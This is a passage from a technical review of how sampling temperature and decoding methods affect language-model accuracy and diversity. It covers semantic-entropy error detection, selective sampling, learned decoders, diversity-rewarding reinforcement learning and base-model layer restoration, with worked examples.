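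A higher temperature can improve a combined answer while making the individual answers worse. In *Stable LLM Ensemble*, Niimi (2025) had Llama 3.1 8B predict the star ratings that customers gave with their restaurant reviews, and took the median of five runs, each with a different example in the prompt. When the temperature rose from 0.8 to 1.5, the average accuracy of a single run fell from 70.7 to 61.0 percent, but the accuracy of the median rose from 71.4 to 76.2 percent. One run was right only 27.5 percent of the time at the higher temperature, but the median limited its influence.

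That result depended on Niimi's method of choosing representative examples. With random examples, the median's accuracy fell from 73.5 to 71.8 percent. Taking a median also requires answers that have an order, such as star ratings, so it can't be used with answers such as Hadoop, Eclipse and Mach.

### Disagreement as a warning

A program can also sample several answers just to see whether they agree, and withhold or look up the answer if they don't. This is the purpose of semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues calculate after grouping the answers by meaning. A language model puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question. If P(c) is the probability that an answer falls in group c, then

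SE = −Σ P(c) log P(c)

where the sum runs over all groups. The full method estimates P(c) from the model's token probabilities. A simpler version, which works about as well, uses the share of sampled answers in each group.

Suppose three of five answers give a person's birthday as 3 July, one gives 15 June and one gives 1 January. The shares are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and the semantic entropy, using natural logarithms, is about 0.95. It would be 0 if all five answers agreed and 1.61 if all five differed. If two dates had two answers each and a third had one, there would still be three distinct answers, but the entropy would rise to about 1.05 because no date would have a majority.

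Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy with ten answers per question, sampled at a temperature of 1. They measured its performance by AUROC, which here is the chance that the method gives a random wrong answer a higher uncertainty score than a random right one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level. Across 30 combinations of model and task, semantic entropy averaged 0.79, and an entropy measure that ignored meaning averaged 0.69.

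Mistakes in grouping answers can cause false alarms. A model asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". Both were right, but the method put them in different groups and flagged a confabulation.

*From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) tried five temperatures from 0.3 to 1.2 and found that higher temperatures did not consistently improve error detection with semantic entropy, which relies on differences in meaning among sampled answers. Answers generally disagreed more at higher temperatures, but the extra disagreement was not always a sign of error.

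The contrast was clearest for detectors that combined measures of disagreement with token probabilities. On HotpotQA, where questions require combining several facts, their average AUROC rose from 0.63 at a temperature of 0.5 to 0.71 at 1.2. On AmbigQA, where questions can have several valid answers, it fell from 0.70 to 0.46. One AmbigQA question is how many people sit on a criminal jury, which depends on the jurisdiction, so different answers can all be right.

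*Small Updates, Big Doubts* (2026) tested semantic entropy alone on trivia questions with a small Llama model. Semantic entropy's AUROC was 0.82 or 0.83 at temperatures of 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0.

Semantic entropy can't detect errors that a model repeats every time, because ten identical wrong answers have an entropy of zero, just as ten identical right answers do. In Pawar and colleagues' tests, the share of wrongly answered questions on which all sampled answers fell into one group ranged from 39 percent on AmbigQA to 99 percent on a set of financial summaries.

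Althoubi cites a 2025 study by Tan and colleagues in which semantic entropy detected errors with an AUROC of 0.88 when the errors varied between samples, but only 0.46 when the model repeated the same error in all 15 samples. The score can fall below 0.5 because a fully repeated error always has the lowest entropy, while some correct answers vary.

A higher temperature doesn't solve this problem, because semantic entropy depends only on the probabilities and not on which answer is right. Suppose a second model swaps two of the probabilities on the capital question, giving Sydney 0.80 and Canberra 0.05. The two models have the same semantic entropy at every temperature, though one is usually right and the other usually wrong. A low temperature hides more errors. *HACK* (2025) found that Mistral models produced some hallucinations that semantic entropy rated as certain at a temperature of 1,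 and more at 0.5.

Token probabilities can reveal some of these errors, since a model may give the same wrong answer each time but assign its tokens less probability than usual. Pawar and colleagues looked at questions where all the answers fell into one group, and found that a measure based on token probabilities was typically higher for wrong answers on six of seven datasets. The values for right and wrong answers overlapped a lot, though, and checking agreement between answers and checking token probabilities can both miss a mistake that the model repeats with confidence. Catching such a mistake requires evidence from outside the model, such as a reliable document.

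### When one unchecked sample reaches the user

In all of these methods, a program compares or tests several attempts before the user sees an answer. An ordinary chatbot reply is a single sample, and a "regenerate" button draws another one. If a model is right 5 percent of the time, its user gets a wrong answer 95 percent of the time, even if its pass@20 is 64 percent.

Variation on a single-answer task is therefore harmful mainly when one unchecked sample reaches the user. A developer can accept wrong answers among several attempts if a good checker will sort through them, but not a wrong date of birth that goes straight to the user.

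## Choosing where in an answer to sample

A temperature setting normally applies to every token of a response, but most tokens in a mathematics solution could change without affecting the result. For example, the solution can start with "First" or "To begin" and say "price" or "cost". A few tokens, such as an intermediate total, determine whether the final answer is right. A program that recognised those positions could take the most probable token there and sample everywhere else. This would vary the wording, and perhaps the method, without changing the answer.

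Troshin, Mohammed and colleagues (2025), in *Control the Temperature*, built such a program and call the method selective sampling. (Troshin also led the earlier study of prompts that ask for several solutions to one problem.)

### A token that changes the total

Their main example is a shopping problem from GSM-Symbolic, a variant of GSM8K with problems generated from templates. Yara buys a jersey for ¥24, leggings that cost ¥13 more, cleats at two-thirds of their usual ¥30, headbands for ¥11 less a ¥1 coupon, a ¥42 bag at half price and a ¥3 water bottle. The total is 24 + 37 + 20 + 10 + 21 + 3 = 115.

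Llama 3.1 8B calculates that two-thirds of 30 is 20, then writes "So the cleats cost". For the next number, it gives 20 a probability of 0.68 and 30 a probability of 0.32. If the program picks 20 and finishes by greedy decoding, the answer is 115. If it picks 30, the model continues with "30 - 20 = 10", as if the cleats were two-thirds off, and the answer is 105.

Truncation doesn't prevent this error. Min-p at 0.1 puts the cutoff at 0.068, far below 0.32, and top-p at 0.9 also keeps both numbers.

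In another problem, the model has to average 22 and 154. After the opening bracket, it gives 22 a probability of 0.88 and 154 a probability of 0.12. Either number could correctly come first in the sum, but sampling 154 is risky because this particular model then writes 154 again. It gets an average of 154 instead of 88 and ends up with 2,310 instead of 1,848.

### Sampling risk

Troshin and colleagues define sampling risk as the accuracy that a model can expect to lose if the program samples the next token instead of taking the most probable one. For the text so far, x, it is

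s-risk(x) = R(x) − E[R([x, v])]

R(x) is 1 if greedy decoding from x leads to the right final answer, and 0 otherwise. [x, v] is x followed by a sampled token v, and E is the average over possible tokens, weighted by their probabilities. Greedy decoding finishes the response in both terms, so the difference between them comes only from sampling v.

For the cleats, R(x) is 1 and the average after sampling is 0.68, so the risk is 0.32. At a temperature of 2, the probability of 30 and the risk both rise to 0.41.

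When the greedy answer is right, sampling risk is the total probability of the tokens that lead to a wrong answer. On the question about Australia's capital, the risk is 0.20 at a temperature of 1. When the greedy answer is wrong, sampling cannot do worse, so the risk is zero or negative. On the award question, greedy decoding gives Hadoop, while sampling gives the correct answer, Mach, 30 percent of the time, so the risk is −0.30.

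### Finding the risky positions

Nobody can calculate sampling risk while answering a new question, because the calculation requires the correct answer. Troshin and colleagues therefore calculated it for training problems and taught a small classifier to predict it. They labelled the training data as follows:

1. They solved each problem by greedy decoding and kept only the solutions with the right answer.
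2. At each position in a solution, up to the 300th token, they took the eight most probable next tokens.
3. They forced the model to use each of the eight in turn, finished the solution by greedy decoding and checked the final answer.
4. They calculated the sampling risk from the results, using the eight tokens' probabilities at a temperature of 3.0, and labelled the position risky or safe.

This can take up to 2,400 completions per problem, but the classifier can be trained on relatively few problems. On GSM-Symbolic, it labelled 87 percent of validation positions correctly after training on 100 problems, 89 percent after 500 and 90 percent with the full training set.

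The labelling rule printed in the paper seems to contain a mistake. It gives a position the label 1 if its risk is below 1 − ε, where ε is 0.05, and 0 otherwise. But greedy decoding solved every training problem correctly, so the most probable of the eight tokens always leads to the right answer, and that token always has at least an eighth of the probability. The risk therefore never exceeds 0.875, which is below the printed cutoff of 0.95, so every position would get the label 1 and the classifier would have nothing to learn.

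The intended rule was probably that a position is risky if accuracy after sampling falls below 0.95, meaning a risk above 0.05. That rule fits the rest of the paper, since it labels the cleats position risky and labels a position safe if nearly all of the probability is on tokens that lead to the right answer.

The classifier uses the model's hidden states, which are lists of numbers that each layer of the model computes for the latest token. With L layers, hidden state h_i at layer i and learned weights w_i, its output is

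s = σ( (1/L) Σ w_i · h_i )

where σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. This is a very small calculation next to the model's own, and the model itself doesn't change. At a position that the classifier marks as risky, the program takes the most probable token. Elsewhere it samples at the chosen temperature, with min-p at 0.1.

The classifier was only moderately good at telling risky positions from safe ones, with an AUROC of 0.73 on GSM8K and 0.78 on Minerva Prealgebra, the pre-algebra part of a set of competition problems. It labelled 93 percent of positions correctly on GSM8K and 85 percent on Minerva Prealgebra, but most positions on GSM8K seem to be safe, so a classifier could reach high accuracy there by marking nearly everything safe.

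### Results on mathematics problems

Troshin and colleagues drew 25 responses per problem from Llama 3.1 8B at a range of temperatures and measured accuracy and diversity. Diversity was the share of short token sequences that were distinct, calculated only over correct responses so that nonsense would not raise a method's score. They then plotted diversity against accuracy across temperatures and used the area under the curve as the overall score.

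| Method | GSM-Symbolic | GSM8K | Minerva Prealgebra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective sampling | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Min-p | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| Top-k | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| Eta sampling | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Epsilon sampling | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Entropy-based dynamic temperature | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Top-p | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.21 |

Epsilon sampling removes tokens below a fixed probability, and eta sampling adjusts that threshold based on the entropy of the next-token distribution. Apart from top-p, the older truncation methods score almost the same. Selective sampling beats min-p by 11 to 20 percent, depending on the test.

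Much of this advantage appears at temperatures that few developers would use. Selective sampling and min-p performed about equally well at 0.5 and below, and the difference between them grew as the temperature rose. At 2.0, some min-p responses broke down into strings of unrelated words, while selective sampling produced more fluent text and more right answers. The method is therefore most useful to developers who want a lot of variety and adds little for those who already use a low temperature.

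The diversity score also measures wording, so two solutions that use the same method in different words count as diverse. The study didn't count how many different wrong answers a model gave to each problem.

At a temperature of 1.0, selective sampling used greedy decoding for 2 percent of tokens on GSM8K, 10 percent on GSM-Symbolic and 37 percent on Minerva. At 3.0, the shares were 17, 20 and 44 percent. (The paper prints these as 0.02, 0.10 and so on and calls them percentages, but they must be fractions. At 0.02 percent, the method would use greedy decoding for one token in 5,000, less than once in most solutions.) The classifier doesn't take the temperature as an input, so the increase probably comes from the text, which contains more odd tokens at high temperatures and may lead the classifier to label more of what follows as risky.

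The GSM8K and GSM-Symbolic figures support the idea that a small share of tokens accounts for much of the risk. The Minerva figures support this less well, because the program turned off sampling at more than a third of positions.

A classifier trained on one set of problems can work on another. One trained on Minerva still beat min-p on GSM-Symbolic, and one trained on all three sets did about as well as one trained on GSM-Symbolic alone. Selective sampling was only slightly better than min-p on multiple-choice questions about law, philosophy, history and psychology. These were the study's closest equivalent to factual questions, but the model still reasoned before answering them.

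### Rules based on probabilities alone

Selective sampling needs labelled data and a classifier for each model. Using the model's token probabilities, as truncation does, would be simpler. Troshin and colleagues took 100 correct solutions to GSM-Symbolic problems and examined the positions where the most probable token was a whole number. Riskier positions tended to have higher entropy, which suggests that a program could use entropy to decide where to sample.

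Entropy-based dynamic temperature (EDT), a method from 2024, does use entropy, but in the opposite direction. It lowers the temperature where the model is confident and leaves it high where the model is unsure. If the developer sets a temperature τ and the entropy at some position is H, the program uses

T = τ × 0.8^(θ/H)

where θ was 0.1 in these tests. For the cleats, H is about 0.63 using natural logarithms, so a temperature of 2.0 falls only to 1.93. If one token had a probability of 0.999 and another had the rest, the temperature would fall to about 0.12. EDT therefore protects tokens that are nearly certain, which helps in a long solution, but it leaves the price of the cleats almost as exposed as before.

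The reasoning behind EDT makes sense for stories, where high entropy often means that many continuations are good. Reversing the rule wouldn't work well either, because entropy is also high where a solution could continue in several equally good wordings. Troshin and colleagues tried a version that decodes greedily below an entropy threshold and uses the full temperature above it, and it did no better than EDT.

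*DiffSampling* (Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2025) instead sorts the tokens by probability, finds the largest drop between neighbours and discards every token after it. For the cleats, the drop from 0.68 to 0.32 is slightly larger than the drop from 0.32 to almost nothing, so only "20" remains. On the capital question, only "Canberra" remains. The method applies the temperature after this cut, so even a very high temperature can't bring "Sydney" back.

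On the award question, the largest drop in probability comes after Mach, so DiffSampling keeps only Hadoop (0.40) and Mach (0.30). At a temperature of 1, it then returns Hadoop, the wrong answer, 57 percent of the time. Given the same probabilities for "Name one Spanish-speaking country", it would discard Peru, Chile and Cuba, which are all correct. Franceschelli and Musolesi argue that the tokens before the cut should be correct, but "correct" here can only mean that they fit the context, and Hadoop fits as well as Mach.

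Examples in the DiffSampling paper show that the cut can be too strict, so the paper proposes two looser versions. One must keep at least 90 percent of the probability, which on the capital question would readmit all four wrong cities. In the paper's tests, which included GSM8K and the competition problems of MATH, DiffSampling's answers were at least as good as those of the methods it builds on, and sometimes more diverse. The paper does not compare it with selective sampling, because the tests cover only methods that need similar amounts of computation.

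An older approach adjusts sampling by position in the sentence rather than by the model's confidence. Factual-nucleus sampling, proposed in 2022, shrinks the top-p shortlist as a sentence goes on and resets it at the start of the next one. If top-p starts at 0.9 and falls by 10% with each token, it is about 0.35 by the tenth. The idea is that the start of a sentence can vary safely, while the details towards the end need to be right. That suits "So the cleats cost 20", but not "Canberra is the capital", where the fact comes first.

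Zhou, Keuper and Fritz, in *Balancing Diversity and Risk in LLM Sampling*, warn that results for adaptive truncation methods on open-ended text depend heavily on how researchers tuned the parameters. This is a reason to give little weight to small differences between these methods, including most of the differences in the table above.

### Decoders that learn when to sample

Newer systems learn to set the temperature for each token instead of using greedy decoding or one fixed temperature throughout. In *Learning Adaptive LLM Decoding*, Su, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained a small decoder that takes the hidden states of Qwen3-4B as input and selects one of four temperatures at every step. They used reinforcement learning, with a reward when the final answer was right.

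On MATH, greedy decoding solved 71 to 72 percent of problems in one attempt, depending on the prompts. The learned decoder solved about 78 percent, and 81 to 82 percent when it was also given the number of tokens left before the length limit. A related decoder that picked one setting for the whole response gained only one or two points over the best fixed setting, so most of the benefit seems to come from choosing a setting for each token.

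Su and colleagues also trained a version whose only input was the entropy. It could have learned to sample either more or less at high entropy, whichever worked, but it solved only 72 percent of the problems. This is the best evidence that entropy alone isn't enough to tell where sampling is safe. The full decoder did tend to leave more randomness at uncertain tokens, but Su and colleagues could not find a simple rule that explained its choices.

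A decoder that samples can beat greedy decoding on a single attempt by learning to sample where that makes a right answer more likely. Selective sampling learns only from problems that greedy decoding gets right, so it learns where sampling does harm. Su and colleagues' decoder was also rewarded when a sampled token turned a wrong solution into a right one, so it could learn to sample where the risk is negative, as on the award question. The gain needs confirming elsewhere, because it is large for such a small addition and the main results come from one small model on one benchmark.

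In *The End of Manual Decoding*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) report smaller gains on more models. Their system, AutoDeco, predicts both a temperature and a top-p value for each token. They trained it on correct solutions, adjusting its predictions to make the tokens in those solutions more probable. This requires small changes in top-p to have small effects, but ordinary top-p either keeps a token or removes it. So during training they used a version that, instead of removing tokens outside the shortlist, reduces their probabilities gradually.

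AutoDeco raised average accuracy on competition mathematics by 0.5 to 3.5 points across four models, compared with plain sampling at a temperature of 1.0, and added 1 or 2 percent to the running time. It did about as well as the best fixed settings found by tuning on the test questions, so its main benefit is that developers don't have to search for good settings.

AutoDeco also improved results on four general tests, though it was trained only on mathematics. The paper reports a gain of 4.4 points on these tests for a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek, but the gain calculated from the individual scores it lists is only 1.6. The other three models gained between 0.8 and 3.4 points.

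Two 2026 papers extend this idea. *Look Inward to Explore Outward* describes training a model together with the component that sets its temperature. *The Optimal Decoder is Tilted Temperature* presents a theory in which the value of each possible next token depends partly on how a checker would judge the finished responses that could follow it.

Hidden states may help these systems because they contain information missing from the final probabilities. *Restoring Exploration after Post-Training* (2026) notes that ordinary decoding uses only the last layer's output, so uncertainty in earlier layers does not directly affect which token is drawn. Hidden states are not essential, though. Troshin and colleagues built a classifier that used only the last ten tokens of text. On Minerva it labelled 79 percent of positions correctly, compared with 85 percent for the main version, and it still did slightly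 better than min-p at temperatures up to 2.

### Using these methods on factual questions

Training any of these decoders requires problems with checkable answers. Developers could use trivia questions with known answers, but the main experiments used mathematics and programming. A classifier also works only with the model that produced its training data, so developers have to train a new one when they change models.

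On a question about a plain fact, selective sampling would ideally vary the wording but always take the most probable token for the name or date. A user who asked five times for a birthday would get the same date in five phrasings. Jain and colleagues recommend this behaviour for such questions, but the date would be right only if the model's first choice was right. On the award question, for example, all five answers would wrongly name Hadoop.

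### What users can still change

All of these methods require control over each draw, and most also require access to hidden states, which commercial providers don't normally expose. Users of the newest commercial models often can't even set a single temperature for the whole response.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave out temperature, top-p and top-k, and warns that some values cause an error. AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* page says that developers using the previous version on Amazon's service can leave out both temperature and top-p or send only one of them, with temperature at 1.0 or top-p at 0.99, and can't set top-k. Anthropic also rejects any non-default value for these settings in Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8.

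The restriction now applies to Anthropic's smaller models too. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), requests with these settings can fail on Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October. The older Claude Sonnet 4.6 apparently still accepts them, since a November note mentions that text generated with non-default values might lack Anthropic's watermark.

In its migration guide, Anthropic tells developers to "use prompting to guide the model's behavior" instead, according to AI Beat (2026), which also points out that the change breaks programs that set the temperature to zero to get repeatable output. An error at least alerts the developer, whereas Gemini 3.6 Flash ignores custom values, so a program that still sends a temperature of zero could run without greedy decoding and without any warning.

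A fixed temperature of 1.0 may reduce consistency somewhat, since the older models that Jain and colleagues tested gave a larger number of distinct answers to factual questions at 1.0 than at zero. A developer who needs every user to see the same answer can store the first response and reuse it, but if that response is wrong, every user will see the wrong answer.

With AutoDeco, users may one day be able to control randomness through the prompt. When Wang and colleagues added a request for low diversity, the system lowered its average temperature by 0.11 and average top-p by 0.06, although they hadn't trained it to do so. After further training, it adjusted its settings in the requested direction more than 95 percent of the time. They have released AutoDeco for several large open-weight models, including GPT-OSS-120B and a version of DeepSeek-V3.1, but did not run full benchmarks on those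 because of the cost.

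## Training models to vary only where variation is wanted

Prompts and decoding rules work on a finished model. A developer who can train the model can also reward variety during training, so that users don't have to ask for it. If training rewards variety on every kind of question, it carries the same danger as a general diversity prompt.

### Rewarding difference

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes diversity-aware reinforcement learning (DARLING). In ordinary reinforcement learning of this kind, the model writes several responses to a prompt and a separate reward model scores their quality. Each response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

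DARLING multiplies the quality score by a measure of how much a response differs from the others. For response i in a group of n, this is

D_i = (1 / (n − 1)) Σ d(i, j)

where the sum runs over the other responses, and d is 1 if a trained classifier judges that two responses differ in meaning and 0 if it judges them the same. If two of four jokes about programming use the same pun on "bug", each of those two has a D of 2/3 and the other two have a D of 1. (The printed formula uses a classifier that outputs 1 for the same meaning, which would reward repetition, but this worked example shows the intention.)

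DARLING did well on open-ended requests. Ordinary training lowered the number of distinct responses that Llama 3.1 8B gave on a diversity benchmark from 5.28 to 2.08, while training with DARLING raised it to 5.49. On one test, responses from the DARLING-trained model also won 55 percent of quality comparisons, against 49 percent with ordinary training.

It also helped on competition mathematics. With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, average accuracy on a single attempt was 26.9 percent, compared with 23.4 percent for ordinary training, and pass@128 was 61.0 percent, compared with 53.4 percent. A program scored each final answer 1 if it was correct and 0 if it was wrong. This score was multiplied by a measure of how different the answer was, so a wrong answer received no reward however unusual it was.

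The results depended on how Li and colleagues measured difference. When they rewarded unusual four-word sequences instead of differences in meaning, the model learned to switch languages or add remarks about how hard the problem was. Its single-attempt accuracy was 22.5 percent, slightly lower than with ordinary training.

### How a rare wrong answer can win

Factual questions in ordinary chat rarely have a perfect checker. Suppose a model is asked for Australia's capital five times and answers Canberra four times and Sydney once. The reward model gives Canberra 0.9 and Sydney 0.5, so it ranks them correctly but gives the wrong answer some credit.

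Each Canberra response differs from only one of the other four, so its reward is 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225. Sydney differs from all four and keeps its full 0.5. The average reward is 0.28, so training makes Sydney more probable and Canberra less probable. To prevent this, the reward model would have to score Sydney below a quarter of Canberra's score. If seven of eight responses were right, it would have to score the wrong one below a seventh of the right ones' score.

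Jain and colleagues tested a task-aware version of DARLING. They replaced the classifier with GPT-4o, which judged whether responses differed using the definition of difference for each prompt's category. For prompts with one correct answer, they also replaced the multiplier D with 1 − D, the share of other responses that agree with the one being scored.

In the example, each Canberra response now scores 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675 and Sydney scores zero, so training favours Canberra. But if four responses say Sydney and one says Canberra, the same rule favours Sydney. The table shows the advantages in both cases.

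| Responses | Answer | Quality only | Quality × difference | Quality × agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Canberra, one Sydney | Canberra | +0.08 | −0.06 | +0.14 |
| | Sydney | −0.32 | +0.22 | −0.54 |
| Four Sydney, one Canberra | Canberra | +0.32 | +0.62 | −0.30 |
| | Sydney | −0.08 | −0.16 | +0.08 |

Training on quality alone moves the model towards Canberra in both cases, because the reward model scores it higher. The agreement multiplier can reverse that ranking. Even with two Canberra responses and three Sydney responses, each Canberra response would score 0.225 and each Sydney response 0.25.

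With a perfect checker, wrong answers would get no reward, but neither would a right answer that appeared only once among five responses. It would agree with no other response, so all five rewards would be zero and training would change nothing. If two of the responses gave matching right answers, a perfect checker would be enough for training to favor them. Rewarding agreement therefore makes a model more consistent, but whether it becomes consistently right depends on the quality score and on how often the model was already right.

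### Preliminary results on Llama

Jain and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with each reward for 1,000 steps, using two sets of 10,000 prompts. One set came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and more than half of its prompts called for creative writing. The other came from UltraFeedback, a preference-training dataset, which they sampled by category for better balance. The table shows the average distinct-answer count, out of five, at a temperature of 1.0.

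| Training prompts | Reward | Single-answer facts | Creative writing | Advice and opinions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | | 1.45 | 2.51 | 1.78 |
| WildChat | Quality only | 4.00 | 1.67 | 1.36 |
| WildChat | DARLING | 4.26 | 3.53 | 1.89 |
| WildChat | DARLING with task-specific judge | 3.89 | 4.36 | 3.32 |
| UltraFeedback | Quality only | 3.94 | 2.58 | 1.51 |
| UltraFeedback | DARLING | 3.53 | 2.16 | 1.33 |
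| UltraFeedback | DARLING with task-specific judge | 3.68 | 3.84 | 2.43 |

The task-specific judge clearly increased variety where users would want it. But on factual questions, every trained version gave more than twice as many distinct answers as the original model. The diversity reward can't be the main cause of this increase, because training on quality alone had nearly the same effect.

The agreement reward helped a little. At a temperature of 0.1, where the original model gave 1.08 distinct answers, the version trained on UltraFeedback with the task-specific judge gave 1.87, compared with 3.15 for quality alone. On WildChat the figures were closer, at 2.58 and 2.79, perhaps because fewer of those prompts were factual and so fewer rewarded agreement. Jain and colleagues write that their version can suppress diversity where it is unwanted, but this is true only in comparison with the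 other trained models.

Ordinary training may have made factual answers so inconsistent because it taught Llama to guess. The original model may often have declined to answer these hard questions, and those refusals would count as a single answer. How far the model moves from its starting point also seems to matter. With direct preference optimization, a different training method, the count at a temperature of 1.0 was 3.43 on WildChat, but 1.64 when the parameter β, which holds the model near its starting probabilities, was ten times larger.

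The scale of the quality scores may have weakened the agreement reward. The reward model gave the original Llama's factual answers an average score of about −0.95 at a temperature of 1.0. If training multiplied raw negative scores, the agreement rule would favor responses that disagreed with the others. Four Canberra responses with a score of −0.5 would each receive −0.375, while a single Sydney response with −0.9 would receive zero, the highest reward in the group.

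Jain and colleagues do not report factual accuracy for the trained models, so their experiments don't show whether the additional answers were mostly wrong. They describe the experiments, which used only one small model, as preliminary.

### Varying only among verified answers

With a reliable checker, training can instead encourage variety only among answers known to be right. d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, built a benchmark of problems with several correct solutions, such as colouring a graph or writing a program. Their checker determines whether a response is correct and which solution it uses.

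Training that rewards only correctness tends to narrow a model to a few solutions. A solution that starts out slightly more likely than others appears more often, so training reinforces it more and makes it even more likely. For a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, the chance that two correct responses used different solutions fell in 14 of 15 comparisons. Stronger models had narrowed too. GPT-5.6 Sol was correct in all 1,024 attempts at 128 graph problems, but its eight attempts at each problem produced an average of only 1.16 different colourings.

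The proposed remedy, Re:Max, stores one verified example of each solution the model finds and keeps training the model on all of them equally. This raised both accuracy and variety across three small models. No wrong answer enters the store as long as the checker is right. The design suggests that the store would hold only one answer to a question about a plain fact, but the benchmark didn't test this because every problem in it has several solutions.

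### Too little variety and too much

Whether a model varies too little or too much depends on what it is supposed to match. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, compare a model with a target distribution, such as the answers that a group of people gave to a survey question. They measure the chance that two independent answers are the same, which for probabilities π(a) is

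C(π) = Σ π(a)²

They then divide the model's value by the target's to get a ratio, R. If R is above 1, the model repeats itself more than the target does, which they call mode collapse. If R is below 1, it varies more than the target, which they call over-dispersion.

On a single-answer question where the target is always the correct answer, the target's C is 1, which no model can exceed. Any variation in the model's answers is therefore over-dispersion. A model that gives Canberra a probability of 0.80 and four other cities 0.05 each has a C of 0.65, so R is also 0.65. But a model that always outputs Sydney has an R of 1, because R compares only the amount of variation.

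Skobelev and colleagues also show why limited training data can cause either problem. With p as the target and b as the average error in the model's probabilities over repeated training runs,

E[R] = 1 + (variance + ‖b‖² + 2p·b) / C(p)

The variance between runs and the squared error can only raise R, but the last term can be negative. For the Canberra model, ignoring variance, the squared error adds 0.05 and the last term subtracts 0.40, which again gives 0.65.

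They fine-tuned four small models from the Gemma and Qwen families on answers to three large opinion surveys. Three of the models began with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, so they repeated themselves far more than the respondents did. The fourth began with a median ratio close to 1 but became much more repetitive after a little training, reaching 2.22 on one survey. With more than about 3,000 training examples, the median ratio was within 10 percent of 1 for every model on every survey.

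A second experiment used human solutions to programming problems and compared the structure of pairs of programs. Before fine-tuning, the two Qwen models produced too much variety and the two Gemma models too little, with medians from 0.74 to 1.64. Fine-tuning moved all four medians closer to 1. The comparison included any program with valid syntax, whether or not it solved the problem, so it doesn't measure correctness.

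Fine-tuning can make answers more accurate if the target is accurate. Skobelev and colleagues prove that the gap between the two values of C is at most the square root of the KL divergence from the target to the model. On a single-answer question with a correct target, that divergence is −ln(q), where q is the model's probability of the right answer, so reducing it to zero makes the model consistent and right. If the target is instead a set of survey answers, and 30 percent of respondents believed that Sydney was Australia's capital, a perfectly fine-tuned model would say so 30 percent of the time.

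### Restoring layers from the base model

Another method requires no training. Because the training that turns a base model into an assistant tends to reduce variety, Zhang, Wang and Soh (2026), in *Not All Layers Need Tuning*, replace a block of the assistant's layers with the corresponding layers from its base model. They call this selective layer restoration. The resulting model is the same size and takes no more compute to run.

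To choose the block, they try every run of consecutive layers on simple requests such as "Generate a random integer in the range [0, 5]". They measure quality as the total probability of the valid characters and diversity as the entropy among them. Of the blocks whose quality is at least 90 percent of the assistant's, they select the one with the most diversity. The search takes an hour or less on one GPU for each of the three models they used, which had 7 to 9 billion parameters.

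They then tested 40 questions with many correct answers, such as "Name a national park in the United States", and drew 128 responses to each. On average, the entropy of the correct answers rose by 113 percent and the share of known correct answers that appeared at least once rose by 170 percent. Precision, the share of responses that were correct, fell by only 1.8 percent.

The choice of layers affected precision. For Qwen2.5-7B, restoring the same number of layers at the end of the model reportedly lowered precision substantially. But the model's 28 layers are numbered 0 to 27, and the main test restored layers 12 to 27, which are already the last 16. Both versions should therefore have restored the same layers, so the paper must have misreported one of the two blocks.

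The small loss of precision is weak evidence about questions with one answer, where spreading probability over more answers usually adds wrong ones. The selection test can't detect this risk either, because the entropy is zero for every block when only one character is valid.

Zhang, Wang and Soh tested layer restoration on one kind of single-answer task, school mathematics from GSM8K, and it improved pass@k for all three models at every number of attempts from 1 to 64. But they used only problems that the original assistant got wrong under greedy decoding, so the test could not show whether restoration also turns right answers wrong. Testing whether it damages factual answers would require an unselected set of questions and a count of the right answers both lost and gained.
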